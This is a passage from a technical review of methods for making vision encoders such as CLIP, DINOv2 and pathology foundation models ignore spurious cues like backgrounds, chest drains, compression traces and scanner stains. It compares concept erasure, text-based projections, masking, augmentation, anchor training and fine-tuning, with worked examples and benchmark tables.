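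Subtracting an attribute's average effect is no safer. In the two-feature example, the average difference between water and land pictures is $(1.8, 4)$, but changing only the background moves an embedding by $(0, 4)$. Subtracting half of the average difference from water pictures and adding half to land pictures puts waterbirds on water at $(0.1, 0)$ and waterbirds on land at $(1.9, 0)$, so the core coordinate now depends on the background. Kim and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to remove patient attributes from X-ray embeddings, so part of the resulting drop in accuracy may have come from deleting information about the disease.

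### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues avoid this problem with TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which computes the covariance between embedding and attribute within each class and deletes the resulting directions, at most two for two classes. Among waterbirds alone, the type of bird doesn't vary, so any covariance with the background comes from the background itself. In the two-feature example, TC-LEACE deletes exactly the spurious coordinate, even when fitted to the biased data, and every group gets 84% accuracy. Fitting the edit requires class and attribute labels, but applying it to new images doesn't.

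They tested both edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest drain. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without one, so $\beta$ is 0.77. The table gives AUROC with frozen RAD-DINO embeddings. The second and third rows compare images of collapsed lungs with images that show neither a collapse nor a drain.

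| Classifier and comparison | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear probe, collapsed lungs with a drain | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Linear probe, collapsed lungs without a drain | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Small neural network, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Before the LEACE edit, collapsed lungs were easier to detect when a drain was present, and afterwards they were harder to detect, as the theory predicts. Some fall in overall AUROC was desirable, because the original probe partly relied on drains. But LEACE also lowered AUROC for patients without drains, where the probe couldn't have used that cue, so it had removed information about the lung itself. TC-LEACE kept most of this information.

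TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong correlation between the attributes. He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. Erasing an attribute mainly makes it harder to compare images that differ in that attribute. For the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. Across all the pairs, most of which were weakly correlated, the improvement was not statistically significant.

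TC-LEACE also needs enough images that break the usual pairing of cue and class. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit it showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the embedding has 768 coordinates. The estimated drain direction for X-rays without a collapsed lung is therefore imprecise, and a linear classifier could still partly detect drains in new images. Waterbirds may pose the same problem, since its training set has just 56 waterbirds on land.

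To preserve task information, SPLINCE (first published as SPLICE) deletes the same direction as LEACE but sets the rest of the edit so that the embedding's covariance with the class label stays the same. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They also prove that if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without a penalty, every edit that deletes the same direction leads to the same predictions. SPLINCE therefore also gives 54% and 96% in the two-feature example.

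With an L2 penalty, the two edits can give different results, because the penalty depends on the scale of the remaining features. With this penalty, SPLINCE gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on two text datasets when the correlation was strong. The paper's only image experiment applies the edit to raw pixels and inspects the resulting pictures. On the chest X-ray embeddings, He and colleagues found that linear classifiers scored within 0.009 of each other after the two edits.

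Joint subspace estimation instead changes which direction is deleted. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fit a bird classifier and a background classifier together with perpendicular weight vectors, which discourages the background classifier from using features of the bird. They repeat the fit to find further directions, use statistical tests to decide when to stop, and delete only the directions assigned to the background. The method outperformed earlier removal methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. It assumes that bird and background occupy perpendicular directions, which may not be true in a trained network.

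### Why nearest neighbours get no guarantee

Linear erasure gives land and water pictures the same average embedding, but kNN compares individual pictures. Suppose forests raise one coordinate by 3, bamboo groves lower it by 3, and water scenes leave it at 0, all with unit noise. If forests and bamboo groves are equally common, land and water already have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear classifier can detect the background from this coordinate. But a kNN classifier with plenty of labelled pictures could tell land from water about 91% of the time. If it were classifying birds, most of a picture's neighbours would share its type of background.

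Real embeddings also keep information that linear classifiers can't use. After LEACE, linear classifiers detected the erased CelebA attributes in new images with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, but small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. He and colleagues didn't test kNN, and a neural network can find patterns that hardly affect distance, so their result doesn't show whether the surviving attributes determine which images are neighbours.

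Erasure may still help kNN considerably. The average squared distance between a land picture and a water picture includes the squared distance between the two group averages, and LEACE reduces that term to zero. The benefit depends on how much of the background's effect is the same shift for every picture. A user would have to measure the benefit, for example by comparing the PathoROB index before and after erasure.

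### Projections built from text

CLIP makes it possible to find the background direction without labelled images. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) describe the cue in words and delete the directions of those descriptions. For Waterbirds, the prompts include "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of a beach". The projection $\Pi$ has the same formula as the one Zhu and colleagues use to hide the class from a biased classifier, with these prompts in place of the class names.

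The zero-shot score of an image embedding $z$ is $w\cdot z$, where $w$ is the text embedding of a class name. Because the projection $\Pi$ is symmetric, $w\cdot \Pi z = \Pi w \cdot z$, so projecting the few class-name embeddings gives the same scores as projecting every image embedding. Chuang and colleagues also calibrate the projection with pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the background is removed.

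*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) uses a simpler variant that combines each class name with every background prompt and averages the resulting text embeddings, so every class has the same mixture of backgrounds. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to choose the words. The model lists attributes that might mislead CLIP on a given task and writes scene descriptions that combine them with the classes.

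Text-based projections use no task data, so biases in that data don't affect them. But CLIP learned its text embeddings from captions, which have their own correlations. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) found that other concepts contaminate these embeddings. It concludes that they are impractical for removing bias and that image embeddings work better.

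Even slight contamination of the text direction matters. Suppose that the text direction for water in the two-feature example is $(0.2, 1)$, which is 11 degrees away from $(0, 1)$, because captions about water often mention waterbirds. Deleting this direction leaves the score $x_c - 0.2x_s$, which correctly classifies 72% of images with matching backgrounds and 92% of images with mismatched ones.

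### One direction or many?

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared projection with counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method of retraining on edited pictures described in the previous section. The task was to classify hair colour in CelebA, with gender matching the class in 98% of the training images. Deleting the gender direction from frozen CLIP embeddings and retraining the linear classifier removed 22.6% of its average error over the four groups, while retraining on edited pictures removed 70.6%.

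The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP spreading a concept over several redundant directions, so that deleting one isn't enough. But the theorem behind LEACE shows that, for an attribute with two values, deleting one suitably chosen direction is enough to stop every linear classifier from detecting the attribute in the data used for the edit. The researchers may have deleted a different direction, or one that also contained hair colour. The comparison also comes from a single run, in which an unbiased classifier judged the edited pictures.

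Bender and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. They searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP for those that influenced a linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings. The probe had learned to tell freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs. To test a direction, they generated pictures with more or less of it and counted how often the probe's answer changed.

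The search found two spurious cues for freight cars: graffiti, which was already known, and a view down the railway tracks, which was new. Retraining the probe on pictures with the tracks edited raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original probe misclassified only two of the 45 test pictures with tracks, so this gain depends on very few pictures. The results support using sparse autoencoders to find unknown cues, but they don't test using them to remove cues, because the researchers retrained the classifier instead of deleting dictionary directions from the embedding.

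### An adversarial layer for compression and camera traces

Image compression is easier to remove safely than a background, because researchers can recompress any photograph and so break the correlation with its content. Stojnić and colleagues used recompressed ImageNet pictures to train a linear layer $f$ that edits the embeddings of a frozen encoder. They trained it against a linear classifier $h$ that tries to read the compression setting from the edited embeddings. The procedure alternates between two steps and repeats them ten times:

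1. Keep $f$ fixed and train $h$ to predict the setting.
2. Keep $h$ fixed and train $f$ to make that prediction fail.

The loss in the second step has three terms. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $m_i$ its setting, $N$ the number of images and $M$ the number of settings, the loss is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot x_i}{\tau}\right) - \frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i=m_j}} \log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \text{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\Big\|\,h(f(x_i))\right),$$

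where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. The first term keeps each embedding close to its original, and the second pushes apart images with the same setting. The third measures how far the predictions of $h$ are from giving every setting equal probability.

The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. For the last column, the network was also trained with the colour and blur augmentations that reduce its sensitivity to such traces. Interference scores are in percentage points.

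| Measure | Original | With the layer | With the layer and augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG settings | 37.3% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, resizing | 63.4% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe accuracy, camera make | 23.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Interference from JPEG settings | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
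| kNN accuracy, ImageNet classes | 78.2% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The layer was trained only on compression settings, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This supports the idea that encoders respond to low-level traces in general. The layer had similar effects on released encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and their kNN accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

Interference from compression fell by 70%, but the probe's accuracy above chance fell by only 30%. A linear layer can reduce a direction's effect on distances by shrinking it without deleting it, but an unpenalised linear probe can compensate by giving that direction a larger weight. The layer is therefore better suited to kNN classifiers and image search than to linear probes.

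Stojnić and colleagues also tested the edited embeddings on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects. Accuracy improved in many cases, especially for the encoders that were most sensitive to compression and camera traces. For less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, the layer sometimes lowered accuracy.

Removing these traces may also make it harder to detect computer-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues classified images as real or generated by their single nearest neighbour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, little better than guessing. Networks trained on data in which compression was strongly correlated with class did noticeably better, so sensitivity to such traces seems to help detection. The researchers didn't test detection after applying the adversarial layer, so the size of any loss is unknown. Because the layer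 leaves the encoder unchanged, a user could keep the original embeddings for detecting generated images and use the edited ones for everything else.

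## Can the encoder itself be made to ignore the cue?

If an encoder gave a waterbird almost the same embedding on land as on water, both nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers built on it would have little information about the background to rely on. Developers can either hide the background from the encoder or train the encoder to respond less to it. Both approaches usually require knowing which pixels belong to the object. Traces of a camera or scanner run through the whole picture, so making the encoder ignore them requires a different kind of training.

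### Masking the background

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) compares two ways to remove the background. Early masking blanks out the background pixels before the picture enters the network. Late masking lets the network process the whole picture, then deletes the intermediate features at background positions. In both cases, a segmentation network supplies the masks, and the researchers train the classification network further with masking in place, then test it on pictures with a different mix of backgrounds.

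Late masking can fail because, by that stage, the features at the bird's position no longer describe only the bird. In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch takes in a weighted average of information from all the patches. In simplified form,

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_j \omega_{ij}\, V h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the vector of patch $j$, $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\omega_{ij}$ add up to 1. A 224-pixel picture has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the bird covers 49 of them and all the weights are equal, 75% of the average comes from the background after a single layer. Real weights are unequal, but some scenery will enter the bird's vectors unless the weights on all background patches are zero. Deleting the background patches afterwards doesn't remove it. In a convolutional network, information spreads only to nearby positions in each layer, but over many layers it can cross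 much of the picture.

Early masking avoids this problem because the scenery never enters the network. It is also the only remedy here that doesn't require access to the encoder's weights, so it works with an encoder available only through a paid interface. However, an encoder trained on complete photographs may represent a bird on a blank background poorly. Every new picture also needs a mask, and finding the bird may require the context that the mask removes. The two-stage transformers of Aniraj and colleagues address this by using the whole picture to find the relevant regions, then classifying from those regions alone.

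No mask can remove a cue that lies in the object's own pixels, such as image compression or the stain on a tissue slide.

### Replacing backgrounds during pretraining

A view-matching encoder tends to retain the background because two views of a photograph usually share it. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tested three ways to break this link:

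- Removal replaces the background with a uniform grey of random brightness.
- Random replacement uses the background of another picture from the same batch.
- Swapping gives the two views different backgrounds and adds a picture of something else on the same background as one of the views. The encoder has to keep this extra picture apart from that view, so matching backgrounds raises its loss.

The connectivity model of Hamidieh and colleagues predicts how much random background replacement should help. Suppose each view independently gets a new background with probability $p$, and the new background is equally likely to be land or water. The background's eigenvalue is then multiplied by $(1-p)^2$ and its coordinate by $1-p$, while the class coordinate stays the same. The earlier rough estimate for Waterbirds put the background coordinate at 1.4 times the class coordinate. Replacing half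 of all backgrounds would reduce that ratio to 0.7, and replacing all of them would reduce it to zero.

Encoders can rely less on backgrounds without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ryali and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 encoders with three view-matching methods and found that background augmentation made them more robust to the changed backgrounds in ImageNet-9. It also raised the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet by about 1 to 2 points. The best encoder reached 76.1%, compared with 76.4% for a network trained on labels. When only 1% of the pictures had labels, swapping backgrounds raised accuracy by 4.0 points with MoCo-v2, one of the three methods.

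The researchers made the masks with a detector that finds the most prominent object, which they had trained without human labels. Considerable errors in the masks did little harm. The augmentations didn't improve performance in supervised training or with a self-supervised method that doesn't match views. The main drawback is that the method changes pretraining itself, which few practitioners could afford to repeat for an encoder as large as DINOv3.

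### Training towards background-free anchors

Zaazou and Thomas instead start from an encoder that is already trained. For each object, they build a target embedding, called an anchor, with little trace of any particular background. They then train the encoder to produce that anchor whatever background the object appears against.

To make an anchor, they cut out an object $x$, paste it onto $K$ random scenes $b_1, \dots, b_K$ and embed each composite $C(x, b_k)$ with a frozen copy of the encoder, $f^*$. The anchor $t$ is the average embedding, rescaled to length 1:

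$$\bar z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^*\big(C(x,b_k)\big), \qquad t = \frac{\bar z}{\lVert \bar z\rVert}.$$

The additivity scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2 led them to assume that a composite's embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. If so, averaging an object's composites keeps the object part, while the background parts average out towards a vector that is the same for every object and so can't help to tell classes apart. The variance around that vector falls as $1/K$, which they confirmed by averaging the embeddings of bare scenes. In the two-feature example, a composite's spurious coordinate is $2$ or $-2$, plus noise. If land and water are equally common, the average of ten composites has a spurious coordinate typically about 0.63 from zero, ignoring the noise.

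They then unfreeze the encoder $f$ and paste each object onto new random scenes. For each composite $\hat x$, training minimises

$$L = 1 - \frac{f(\hat x)\cdot t}{\lVert f(\hat x)\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

which is zero when the embedding points in the same direction as the anchor. The standard setup uses about 5,000 birds, ten scenes per anchor and five scenes per bird in the second phase. Afterwards, the encoder is frozen again and a linear probe goes on top.

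The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the 100% columns, every training image for the probe had a matching background.

| Method | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Control: same composites, trained on labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
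| Anchor training | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Anchor training did slightly better than last-layer retraining at 95%, and it still worked when the probe's training data had no exceptions, where last-layer retraining is impossible. But the encoder had already seen the missing combinations, because it was trained on composites that used masks to place each bird on random scenery. The composites were also made from CUB and Places, the same two collections used to make Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the validation and test sets, so the encoder hadn't seen the test birds, but it had trained on very similar cut-and-paste pictures.

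The control, which trained the encoder to predict class labels on the same composites, shows how much such pictures help by themselves. It closed most of the gap between the original encoder and anchor training, but its result depends heavily on the starting encoder. Across four versions of CLIP with different pretraining data, the control's worst-group accuracy ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while anchor training scored between 91.1% and 92.2%. In a similar test with men and women pasted into construction sites and kitchens, the control did slightly better than anchor training in one case, with 76.2% against 75.8%.

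Averaging over many scenes helps, but anchors made from a single composite still gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.1% for anchors made from 16. An anchor made from a single composite retains its whole background. In the second phase, however, the encoder is given the same bird on other backgrounds, so it can match the background's contribution to the anchor only by memorising the bird.

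Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random perpendicular vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, to test whether the anchors need to carry any meaning. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on real photographs from CounterAnimal it was only 11.7% for telling bramblings from bulbuls and 7.1% for telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. Average accuracy on these two-way tasks was 23.1% and 14.7%. If the encoder had only lost the information that distinguishes the birds, a classifier would do no better or worse than guessing, at about 50%, so the probes had probably learned something that led to wrong predictions on the test photographs. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a trained encoder will work elsewhere.

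With proper anchors, the benefit did carry over to real photographs. On both CounterAnimal pairs, worst-group accuracy was over 10 points higher than with the original encoders, even though background and class matched perfectly in the probe's training data. Zaazou and Thomas also tested vehicles from NICO++, a collection of real photographs sorted by context. For cars and trucks, worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points with CLIP. They had left trucks out of the composites, so the encoder had learned to ignore the backgrounds of vehicles in general, not just those of the kinds it was trained on.

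Nobody has reported kNN results for these encoders, but kNN classification should improve. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far swapping the background moves a class's average embedding, relative to the spread of the embeddings. This shift became about 14 times smaller with both CLIP and SigLIP 2, but only about three times smaller in the label-trained control.

The method needs fairly little data. Fifty segmented birds came within 3% of the full result, as long as each appeared on at least 16 scenes. Rough masks also worked. With CLIP and no exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact outlines, 89.9% with outlines that included a margin of the original background, and 82.5% with plain rectangles. All the experiments ran on a single GPU.

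The trained encoder is much less versatile, though. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms and from 92% to 1% on canyons. Training the whole encoder further on the biased Waterbirds images undid much of the benefit, so users have to keep it frozen. Pasting objects onto new scenes also can't help with a cue that is part of the object, such as gender in CelebA.

### Altering the late layers

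Hamidieh and colleagues tried to weaken spurious cues without masks or group labels. Their method, LateTVG, changes how a self-supervised encoder produces the two embeddings that it learns to match. One view of a photograph goes through the normal encoder $f$. The other goes through $\tilde f$, a copy in which the smallest weights in the last few layers have been set to zero. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are two random augmentations, training brings

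$$f\big(T_1(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde f\big(T_2(x)\big)$$

closer together. The encoder then has less reason to use features that disappear when the late layers lose their small weights. Hamidieh and colleagues expect this to help the rare groups, because earlier work found that removing weights from a network mainly harms its performance on unusual examples. Training should then pay more attention to those examples.

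They again trained encoders from scratch and fitted probes to balanced images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for LateTVG is the average of its five best settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LateTVG |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | 43.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.9% |

These gains are optimistic, because choosing the five best of many settings favours LateTVG. The paper also reports larger gains for the single best setting, but at least one of those can't be right as printed. It lists a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1% on MetaShift, but worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy.

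On Waterbirds, average accuracy was still only 55%, whereas a SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% without LateTVG. Starting from a well-trained encoder therefore helped far more than altering the late layers of a poor one. Nobody has shown that LateTVG improves a large pretrained encoder.

In another test, Hamidieh and colleagues trained encoders on Hard ImageNet, 15 classes in which classifiers rely heavily on context, and then greyed out the object in the test pictures. LateTVG lowered accuracy on these pictures, which they interpret as less reliance on context, but it lowered accuracy on the original pictures by almost the same amount. With the strongest alteration, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 50.7% with the object greyed out and from 79.5% to 68.4% with the object visible. These results could also mean that the encoder became worse overall.

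### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

In pathology, the main nuisances are stain and scanner, which affect every pixel and so can't be cut away like a background. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten pathology encoders further to make them less sensitive to both. The average PathoROB index, which compares how many of an embedding's neighbours match its content with how many match its hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every encoder improved. The table shows six of the ten, with their average accuracy on the 16 patch datasets of another benchmark, THUNDER.

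| Encoder | PathoROB index, before → after | kNN, before → after | Linear probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 75.7 → 76.1 | 80.2 → 79.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 74.0 → 77.7 | 79.3 → 80.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 83.3 → 83.4 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 80.0 → 81.7 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 79.7 → 78.7 | 83.5 → 82.4 |
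| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 82.9 → 82.6 | 84.8 → 85.1 |

The effect on patch classification was mixed and mostly small. The kNN score rose for seven of the ten encoders and the linear-probe score for six. Results on whole slides were more consistent. The average score over 63 tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues summarise the three benchmarks as a 43% improvement in performance, but this figure comes from the encoders' ranks, which small differences in accuracy can change a great deal.

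The improvement extended to hospitals whose data was not used in fine-tuning. The researchers clustered lymph-node patches from five such hospitals by their Phikon-v2 embeddings. Before fine-tuning, the clusters followed the hospital and were unrelated to whether a patch contained tumour. Afterwards, they followed the presence of tumour and were almost unrelated to the hospital. Phikon improved less, with its index on lymph nodes rising only from 0.011 to 0.244, so its embeddings still reflected the hospital more than the tissue type.

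Filiot and colleagues also argue that editing finished embeddings can't fully remove the scanner's influence. They used the output of each layer of an encoder, H-optimus-0, to match pieces of tissue across scans from different machines. After fine-tuning, the encoder reached a given level of matching success about eight layers earlier than before. This shows that fine-tuning changed much of the network, but not that a simpler edit to the finished embeddings would have failed. In their maps of the original embeddings, changing the scanner looked like a nearly constant shift, which a linear edit might remove, but they didn't test one.

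The paper describes the fine-tuning as label-free but doesn't explain how it works. All four authors work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved encoders. Others can use and test those two, but can't apply the method to their own encoders.

An openly described alternative comes from Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*. Instead of changing an encoder's weights directly, they add a small trainable correction to each weight matrix $W$:

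$$W' = W + AB.$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, here with an inner dimension of 16, so the correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. They used a variant, DoRA, which also learns the size of the weights separately from their direction. They trained the corrections with DINO's view-matching task on unlabelled lung cancer slides and varied the colours of the views strongly, across every possible hue. An encoder has to ignore colour differences to match such views, which fits the earlier finding that colour and blur augmentations reduce sensitivity to image processing.

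Bøe and colleagues sorted patches from three sources into 200 clusters and measured the share of each cluster that came from its most common source. With Phikon, this share fell from 98.6% to between 57% and 60%, depending on which source they had used for training. With Virchow2, it fell from 63.2% to between 50% and 57%. Their ideal of one third assumes equal numbers of patches from each source, but the largest source supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides, and they took 100 patches from each slide. If they clustered all these patches, the share in perfectly mixed clusters would be about 49%, close to the 50% reached by the best version of Virchow2.

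However, they didn't measure how well the adapted encoders predict anything about the patients. Strong colour changes could also remove useful information, since pathologists use stain colour to recognise cell structures. Filiot and colleagues did test their encoders on medical tasks, so their evidence is stronger even though their method is secret.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Cues it covers |
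|---|---|---|
| Early masking | a mask for every picture, including new ones | anything outside the object |
| Background augmentation | automatic masks and a full pretraining run | anything outside the object |
| Anchor training | at least 50 segmented objects, a collection of scenes and one graphics processor | anything outside the object |
| LateTVG | self-supervised training, without masks or metadata | in principle any, but with uneven gains |
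| Fine-tuning of Filiot and colleagues | an unpublished method | stain and scanner |
| DoRA adapters | unlabelled slides and a choice of augmentations | whatever the augmentations vary, mainly colour |

None of these methods requires labels for the background or the hospital during training. A mask only has to mark where the object is, so it can also remove scenery that nobody listed as a cue. Masking doesn't help when the cue overlaps the object, as a chest drain does on an X-ray of the lungs. Colour augmentation can also reduce stain differences that nobody recorded, but there is no reason to expect it to affect a cue that is a shape.

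LateTVG comes closest to covering unanticipated cues, but it has the least information about which features to keep. Without a mask, a label or a chosen augmentation, nothing in a photograph of a duck on a lake indicates that the duck is the subject and the lake is the spurious cue.
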